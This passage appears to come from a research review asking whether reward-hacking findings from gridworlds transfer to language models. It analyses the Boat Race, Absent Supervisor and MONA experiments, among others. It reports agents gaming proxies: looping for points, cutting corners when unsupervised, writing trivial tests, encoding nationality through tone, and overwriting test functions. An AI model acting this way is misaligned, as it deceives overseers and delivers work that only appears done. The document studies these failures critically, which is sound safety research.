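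Two of the five cases also depend on what the experimenters chose as the true reward. In the COVID-19 simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. It scored badly on the true reward, which includes a political penalty for acting before people can see an outbreak. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced medical risk but used more insulin, and the true reward was based on the patient's expected cost. At the paper's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units. Many doctors would probably prefer the larger network's treatment.

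The correlation between a proxy and the true reward depends on which situations the policy visits. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation in most cases, even where hacking occurred, except when average speed was the proxy for journey time. Laidlaw and colleagues found a clear positive correlation for the same pair of measures when they used human driving as the base policy. The two findings are compatible because a proxy can track the true reward under ordinary driving and stop doing so once an agent optimises the proxy.

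*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on Laidlaw and colleagues' definition and trains agents against an adversarially chosen reward. It reports better worst-case performance than their method across several environments. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested their reward repairs on traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations. If much of the field develops remedies on the same few problems, the remedies may become tailored to those problems, however many seeds each paper uses.

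### How people write reward functions

To make the proxy for a toy test, the experimenter writes a correct reward and then adds a flaw on purpose. Outside these tests, practitioners mostly adjust a reward by trial and error until their agent learns well, so its flaws are accidental and may depend on the algorithm they were using.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people design reward functions in one-hour sessions. The participants came from four American research universities, and 17 were PhD students. To count as an expert, a person had to have researched reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed an in-depth course.

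The task, Hungry Thirsty, is a gridworld of 4 by 4 or 6 by 6 cells with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the true score is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

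Giving the agent 1 point whenever it isn't hungry and 0 otherwise was a correct reward, and all the algorithms on offer could learn from it. But 97% of participants added other rewards to guide the agent. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The agent maximises its total reward, and the best policy under this scheme is to stay at the water and never eat, even though each number looks reasonable as a judgement of how good that state is.

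Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least some layouts. Most of the failures appeared only when food and water were far apart. On the smaller board, the walk between them takes 3 steps in the easiest layout and 9 in the hardest, so the chance of arriving without becoming thirsty falls from about 73% to about 39%. A reward that makes the trip worthwhile in the easiest layout may not do so in the hardest, and a designer who tested only the easiest would miss the flaw.

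Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of participants (15 of 22) overfitted their reward to an algorithm or its settings. The 22 were those who had tried more than one reward and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layout. The researchers retrained each person's rewards with three standard algorithms and counted overfitting if any earlier reward beat the final one with any algorithm by 20,000 points, or 4 steps per episode, averaged over ten runs. Participants tried about four rewards each, so a typical person had around nine chances to count as overfitting. Luck may explain some of the 15 cases, but others are unmistakable, such as the participant who dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN for one that scored 1,031.

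Computational experiments in the same gridworld support the broader point. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by the true score of the agents they produced, then changed one setting and ranked them again. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.07 when they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 when they changed the learning rate. Comparisons between four algorithms, on a smaller set of reward functions, gave correlations between −0.08 and 0.25. Each score is an average of ten runs, and the remaining noise pulls the correlations towards zero, so the true values may be somewhat higher.

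A flawed reward that one learning algorithm exploits may be harmless with another, so studies of reward hacking also need to test several algorithms. A reduction measured with only one may not hold for others, even in the same gridworld. The study has a similar limit, since all of its evidence comes from one gridworld.

### Does failing a toy test rule a method out?

Researchers who use small environments can accept all these gaps and still defend the tests as a filter, on the grounds that a method that fails in a tiny gridworld is probably not worth an expensive trial. This is close to what Leike and colleagues meant by minimal safety checks.

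How strongly a failed toy test counts against a remedy depends on how often good remedies fail such tests. Suppose 20% of proposed remedies would work in a large system, and 30% of the useless ones pass the toy test. If 90% of the good ones also pass, a remedy that fails has only a 3% chance of being good, so dropping it makes sense. If only half of the good ones pass, a remedy that fails still has a 15% chance of being good, not much below the original 20%.

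Good methods can fail for reasons that have little to do with their merits. During development, MCVL let hacks through when its comparisons covered too few steps. If Opryshko and colleagues had stopped there, they would have discarded a method that later matched the Oracle on the same boards. A failure is therefore better evidence about a method once researchers have made a fair attempt to tune it.

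A small environment may also lack something the method needs, such as a good reference policy. The penalty for straying from a reference policy often couldn't work in the MCVL gridworlds, where the reference was Frozen. In their traffic environment, Laidlaw and colleagues could use human driving as the reference, which is already fairly good. In the earlier invented example, the reference had a return of 10, the Oracle 20 and the hacking policy 100, and no penalty strength λ worked. If the reference instead earned 18 and lay at a distance of 0.05 from the Oracle, any λ between about 20 and 40 would work, even with the hacking policy still as far from the reference as before.

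Small networks can cause failures too. Opryshko and colleagues attribute the weaker detection on the board with ten supervisors to the small size of their network. A network trained on varied images might do better, but the gridworld tests can't show whether it would.

Small tests are most trustworthy as a filter when a method fails at what it is designed to do, with its requirements met and its settings reasonably tuned. It is hard to find out how often they filter out good methods, because researchers would have to run large trials of methods that had already failed small ones, and the filter is meant to avoid the expense of those trials.

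## Whether findings carry over to language models

Companies now train language models with reinforcement learning, and researchers often defend gridworld studies of reward hacking by saying that the lessons will apply there too. This could mean that language models hack their reward in the same situations as gridworld agents, that they do so for the same reason, or that a remedy that works in a gridworld also works on them, perhaps to the same extent. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, if two systems use the same exploit for different reasons, a remedy that addresses one system's reason may do nothing for the other.

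To observe whether a finding carries over from toy environments to language models, researchers have to give both kinds of agent the same hazard and score them in the same way. A boat that shuttles between two cells and a chatbot that flatters its users both earn reward for behavior their designers didn't intend, but this similarity isn't evidence that findings about one apply to the other.

### Language models in text gridworlds

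Çağatan and Zhao turned AI Safety Gridworlds into text and tested four models from 2025 on it without further training: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, and the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-235B. Each prompt contained the board drawn in characters, the symbol representing the model, the four possible moves and the model's last few steps. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps, spread over five evaluation seeds.

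The first two rows show what the intended behaviour and the exploit earn in 50 steps of Boat Race.

| Boat Race, 50 steps | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Only sails laps | 25 | 50 |
| Only moves back and forth | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −19.0 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |

Çağatan and Zhao present GPT-5-mini as the model that hacks. In their example episode, it starts moving back and forth after step 36 and continues even after its output mentions the oscillation. But a boat that moved back and forth for the whole episode would earn 25 points of proxy reward, so the loop can account for only part of GPT-5-mini's play. The model with the highest proxy reward also had by far the highest true reward, which is the opposite of what hacking would produce.

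In Absent Supervisor, crossing the penalty cell on the shortcut always subtracts 30 points from the true reward, but subtracts them from the proxy reward only when the supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the proxy reward and 13.39 on the true reward, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 25.80 and 12.30. Dividing the gap between the two rewards by 30 shows that the models crossed unsupervised in 49 and 45 of their 100 episodes, about as often as the supervisor is absent, and they also crossed when the supervisor was present.

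An agent maximizing proxy reward wouldn't do that. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) uses a similar board, on which a detour around the cell earns 41 points. The shortcut earns 47 points of proxy reward without a supervisor and 17 with one, or 32 on average. An agent that always takes the shortcut therefore does worse on both scores than one that always detours. These models apparently didn't understand the penalty cell, so they can hardly have been exploiting the supervisor's absence.

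Tomato Watering gives better evidence. GPT-5-mini scored 13.26 on the proxy and 3.41 on the true reward, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. GPT-5-mini therefore did better on the proxy and worse on the true reward, as the formal definition of a hackable pair requires. But the published prompts show the board and recent moves without any rewards, and nobody had trained these models on these rewards, so a model that steps onto the bucket may only be finding out what the bucket does.

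A high true reward can be just as misleading. In the Safe Interruptibility environment, one tile may shut the agent down, and the true reward measures whether the agent leaves that mechanism alone. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27, close to the maximum. Çağatan and Zhao read its reasoning and found that it had misidentified the shutdown tile as an object to collect. It moved straight onto the tile and, after the shutdown, inferred that it had picked the object up.

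Çağatan and Zhao also asked whether the models failed only because the prompt didn't state the goal. When the prompt told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race, its true reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96 and its proxy reward from −19.94 to 6.82. They stress that it still trailed Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which scored 48.42 without being told. But adding one sentence closed more than half of the gap between the two models, so ambiguity explains a good part of this model's failure.

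### Training on the proxy reward

The second half of the study is much stronger evidence, because here the models did train on the proxy. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters using GRPO, a common algorithm for language models. Each model made four attempts from each starting position, and GRPO made the moves in the better-scoring attempts more likely.

At 7 billion parameters, they ran three seeds in each of four environments. At 14 billion, they ran three seeds only in the two robustness problems, where hacking can't occur. They stopped the 14-billion runs in Boat Race and Absent Supervisor before convergence to save money, and don't state how many seeds those runs used. For the two smallest models, the seeds appear only as separate lines in the plots.

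In Boat Race, models of every size learned to move back and forth. For the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the proxy reward reached about 22 out of 25 and the true reward ended near 0. This is an observed case of the failure carrying over to language models, because the board, scores and exploit are the same as in the original test, which A2C and Rainbow failed.

Çağatan and Zhao accurately describe the result as a widening gap between the two rewards. They also write that training fails to improve the true reward and can make it worse, but their measurements from before training don't support this. In Boat Race, the 7-billion-parameter model started with a proxy reward of −24.2 and a true reward of −23.1, and training raised the true reward by about 23 points. In Absent Supervisor, its true reward rose from −56 to about 10 in two of the three runs. The untrained models mostly wandered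 until time ran out, so a designer would prefer the trained ones despite the larger gap.

The gap also does not show that behaviour changes between model sizes. The first three rows below use the rewards from Gallego's board, with a supervisor in half of the episodes.

| Absent Supervisor | Proxy reward | True reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always detours | 41 | 41 | 0 |
| Always takes the shortcut | 32 | 17 | 15 |
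| Takes the shortcut only when unsupervised | 44 | 29 | 15 |
| 7-billion model, two of three runs | About 25 | About 10 | 15 |
| 14-billion model, unfinished | About 40 | About 25 | 15 |

The 7-billion model's scores look like those of an agent that always takes the shortcut, which doesn't score well even on the proxy. The 14-billion model's scores are closer to those of an agent that takes the shortcut only when unsupervised. If so, only the larger model learned the real hack, and it also did more of what the designer wanted than the smaller one. By Çağatan and Zhao's rounded figures, the gap is about 15 points for both models, although they say it narrows at 14 billion parameters. Counting shortcuts separately for supervised and unsupervised episodes would show what each model learned.

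### Initial competence as an explanation

Çağatan and Zhao think language models hack these boards because they start out too competent. A model can already read the board and head for the nearest reward, so it settles on the first strategy that pays and never tries the safe one. To test whether better exploration or feedback would help, they tried four changes:

- an algorithm that compares individual moves made from the same position, and not only whole attempts
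- a prompt telling the model to consider unexplored areas and to question the obvious move
- a memory of ten past steps in place of two
- a bonus for randomness in the model's output

None of these methods solved the problem. The exploration prompt delayed the unsafe strategy in Absent Supervisor but did not prevent it. A small randomness bonus had no effect, and a bonus ten times larger made the output incoherent.

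These failures are evidence about the four changes, but only weak evidence for the proposed cause. A2C and Rainbow started with no knowledge of the board and still learned to move back and forth in Boat Race, so initial competence isn't necessary for that hack. The base models also scored near the bottom in every environment before training, which suggests they weren't very competent to begin with.

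A simpler explanation for Boat Race is that laps and back-and-forth moves earn the same proxy reward, so GRPO would not favour laps even if more exploration led the model to try them. In Absent Supervisor, exploration might help the 7-billion-parameter model discover that the detour earns more proxy reward than always taking the shortcut. But an agent earns the most proxy reward by taking the shortcut only when unsupervised, so a model that explored thoroughly would learn to hack more skilfully.

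An experimenter could test the competence explanation by teaching a model to sail laps before training it on the proxy reward. If the model then drifted into moving back and forth, the reason couldn't be that it had never found the safe strategy.

Some failures happen because the language models misread text, a problem the original agents didn't have. In Island Navigation, where stepping into water ends the episode with a bad score, the smaller models mistook water for the goal. Ending the episode early also avoided further step penalties, so training reinforced the mistake. One run of a 14-billion-parameter model reached the real goal and scored about 45, but other runs at that size didn't do so reliably. This misreading isn't reward hacking, since the proxy and the true reward agree here, but it can accidentally lower or raise a hack rate.

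### Five gridworlds and five office tasks

Gallego paired five gridworlds with text scenarios meant to contain the same hazards, and tried the same remedy on both. In the text version of the Side Effects gridworld, for instance, the agent migrates a database. It can change the structure step by step or overwrite everything at once. Overwriting is faster but destroys data, just as pushing a box into a corner in the gridworld is faster but can't be undone.

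The remedy doesn't change the model's weights. It works in rounds:

1. The model reads a short set of written instructions and plans its actions for several episodes (three in the gridworlds, five in the text scenarios).
2. A simulator carries out the plans and returns the proxy reward, plus a one-bit warning for each step that was dangerous. The warning gives no reason.
3. The model compares the episodes, guesses what caused the warnings and rewrites its instructions.

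After three rounds, Gallego scored the result. He repeated the whole procedure with three seeds on each of two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. In Side Effects, the warnings led Claude to write that entering the box's cell is dangerous from the north and safe from the west.

With the remedy, all three runs of both models finished every text scenario without a warning. In the gridworlds, the median number of warnings was also zero, but some runs still had warnings. The paired tasks differ in what they reward, which makes this agreement less encouraging. The table gives the proxy reward for safe and unsafe behaviour, and Claude's median true reward with fixed instructions and with the remedy.

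| Gridworld and text counterpart | Proxy in gridworld, safe / unsafe | Proxy in text, safe / unsafe | True reward in gridworld | True reward in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side Effects, database migration | 43 / 45 | 46 / 48 | 38 → 43 | 37 → 46 |
| Off Switch, software deployment | 42 / 38 | 47 / 47 | 38 → 42 | 47 → 47 |
| Absent Supervisor, compliance review | 41 / 47 | 39 / 27 | 17 → 25 | 15 → 39 |
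| Boat Race, support tickets | 10 / −5 | 10 / 30 | 20 → 20 | −10 → 10 |
| Whisky and Gold, coding plug-in | 44 / 1 | 43 / −3 | −4 → 44 | −8 → 43 |

(The second row covers episodes without an interruption, and the proxy rewards in the third row are for episodes without a supervisor or auditor.)

The first pair is the only one in which unsafe behaviour earns more proxy reward in both versions, and its results do transfer. With fixed instructions, both models usually chose the destructive action in the gridworld and always chose it in the database task. With the remedy, they mostly stopped, though in one of its three gridworld runs Claude still pushed the box into the corner in every final episode.

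Boat Race differs most from its counterpart, in which an agent handles support tickets. The agent gets 3 points for closing a ticket without solving it and 1 point for solving it, so cheating triples the proxy reward. In Boat Race, Gallego's "hacking" policy sails the wrong way and earns less reward than an honest one. With fixed instructions, both models therefore sailed correctly but closed every ticket without solving it.

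Gallego also ran the procedure without warnings, so the model revised its instructions using only the proxy reward. He concludes that this accelerates reward hacking. His most striking example is Boat Race, where Claude's median true reward was −10 instead of 20. But its median proxy reward was also lower, at −5 instead of 10, so the model hadn't found a way to earn undeserved reward. In the ticket task, the same procedure raised Claude's true reward from −10 to −1. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because this version included a message after every episode that there had been no safety warnings, even when the model's actions were dangerous. Leaving out that message would have made a better control.

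In Absent Supervisor, an agent can behave unsafely without triggering a warning. The simulator issues a warning only when the true reward falls below the proxy, which happens on the penalty cell only when the supervisor is absent. One Claude run with fixed instructions had no warnings and averaged 17 on both the true and proxy rewards, so it must have taken the shortcut in all three episodes while the supervisor happened to be present.

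Claude's three runs with the remedy had true rewards of 17, 25 and 41. The run that scored 25 also had no warnings, and its score equals the average of one detour and two supervised shortcuts. Gallego writes that the remedy reached 41 on both models, but 41 was the best of Claude's three runs. In the compliance task, all three runs reached the best score, but so did the version without warnings, because cheating brings no advantage there.

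### MONA in a gridworld and in language tasks

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a remedy designed for hacks that take several steps to carry out. An ordinary agent values an action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards that may follow. A MONA agent in state s chooses the action a that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what actually happens next. In Camera Dropbox, the gridworld where an agent can block a camera and then score twice, each step costs 0.01 and each box earns 1 point. An ordinary agent gains from spending ten extra steps on blocking the camera, because they cost 0.10 and bring in a second point. A MONA agent gets no credit for the second point when it blocks the camera, so it will do so only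 if the overseer approves.

The two language tasks use Gemini 1.5 Flash and have two steps each. In the first task, the model writes tests for a programming problem, then writes a program and earns a proxy reward if it passes those tests. A judge checks that the tests are correct but not that they're thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests that almost any program would pass. With MONA, it earned less proxy reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests. Farquhar and colleagues ran the training ten times with each method.

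The second task used five runs per method. The model summarises a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decides from the summary alone. The researchers made up the data so that the right decision always matched nationality but matched cash flow only 70% of the time. Ordinary training produced summaries that signalled nationality through their tone. In one example, a Welsh applicant and an English applicant have identical finances, with expenses just below income, but the summaries call the Welsh applicant's position healthy and the English applicant's precarious. When the researchers swapped nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary model's score fell sharply and the MONA model's stayed the same.

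The results agree in direction across the gridworld and both language tasks, which is the best evidence that a remedy can work in both settings. It's less clear that the remedy works in the same way. In the gridworld, the overseer's judgement was essential, and Farquhar and colleagues computed it from a policy that already behaved as intended. When they added noise to this judgement, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task, and planning too far ahead brought the hacking back. The language experiments compare only full planning with one-step planning, so they can't show whether the same trade-off exists there.

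In the loan task, the overseer's judgement seems hardly to have mattered. The researchers once accidentally reversed its sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and got much the same results. They suggest that the model was already inclined not to mention nationality. MONA's benefit in this task therefore probably came from the one-step planning.

In the language tasks, hacking returned when the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with the actual decision of a second, fixed model. The first model learned to sway the second through the tone of its summaries. Testing only on a board with boxes and walls would not reveal an exploit like this. MONA also can't stop one-step hacks, such as writing a program that looks up the expected answers to the tests.

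Two choices limit what these experiments show about how often language models hack. Gemini was already good at programming, so Farquhar and colleagues told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, to leave room for training to improve it. They believe this affected how it explored. They also built a task in which two agents bid in a series of auctions and could earn more by secretly taking turns to win. The agents tried this but always returned to honest bidding, so there was no hacking for MONA to prevent. The researchers reasonably left this task out of their test of MONA and described it in an appendix. It is still relevant to how often models hack, because it is a case where ordinary training didn't lead to hacking.

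### Seeds in language-model training

A coding benchmark from 2025 shows how much a few seeds can matter. Its designers trained a small language model to solve programming problems and left a loophole that let it replace the function that ran the tests. The model almost never did this before training, but it learned to do so in every run without protection.

They compared several interventions, with three runs each. Some penalised attempts that a monitor flagged as hacking, some dropped those attempts from training, and others used a prompt that permitted the exploit during training but was removed at test time. Penalties generally prevented hacking best, followed by dropping attempts, and the prompts were the least reliable. Inaccurate monitors reduced the model's programming ability, especially when combined with penalties.

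Most runs ended with either almost no hacking or a great deal of it, so an intervention's rank often depended on a single run. If one of three runs hacks with one intervention and none of three hacks with another, Fisher's exact test gives p = 1. The benchmark's significance tests average the three runs and then treat each programming problem as an observation. They can show that these particular models differ, but not that newly trained ones would. The designers warn that they would often have drawn the wrong conclusion from a single run.

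| Study | Model | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, main experiment | Very small language model | 10 |
| Zhang | Small language models | 5 |
| Coding benchmark | Small language model | 3 |
| Çağatan and Zhao | 7 billion parameters | 3 |
| Çağatan and Zhao | 14 billion parameters | 3, only where hacking can't occur |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10 and 5 |
| Gallego | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash | 3, without changing the model |

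Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported reduced hacking using unusually many runs for a model of this kind. Even if none of their ten MONA runs in the programming task hacked, the true share of runs that hack could still be as high as 26%. With five runs in the loan task, it could be as high as 45%. Other developers mostly report repairs, such as the environment fixes in *Avalon-M1*, and these reports can't show how much hacking would vary between runs.

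Changing the seed also varies less in language model experiments than in most gridworld experiments. In the MONA experiments, it changed the order of the training data and the random choices of words, but every run started from the same pretrained Gemini model rather than from new random weights. Ten runs from one pretrained model are therefore closer to ten runs on one gridworld board, and a claim about language models in general needs several pretrained models as well as several seeds. Gallego used two model families, which is a small step towards this.

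### Occurrence, cause and size

There is good evidence that language models can learn the same hacks as gridworld agents, mainly because models of four sizes learned the Boat Race exploit from the original rewards. But the evidence that these hacks share a cause is poor. The competence explanation doesn't fit the older agents, and a tie in the proxy reward would explain Boat Race for both the older agents and the language models. Çağatan and Zhao suggest that the same mechanism causes hacking in commercial systems, but this is only an analogy for now because they leave a demonstration with coding or tool-using agents to future work.

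MONA and Gallego's one-bit warnings each reduced unsafe behaviour in a gridworld and in at least one language task with a real incentive to behave unsafely. Nobody has shown that the size of a reduction carries over. The MONA experiments measure different things in the gridworld and the language tasks, and the gains from one-bit warnings differ widely between the gridworld and the matching language task in most pairs.

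Comparing how much a remedy reduces hacking in a gridworld and in a language model would take far more runs than these studies had. Suppose every agent hacks without the remedy in both settings, and the remedy cuts the share of hacking runs to 20% in the gridworld but only to 50% in the language model. An experimenter would need about 39 runs with the remedy in each setting for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.
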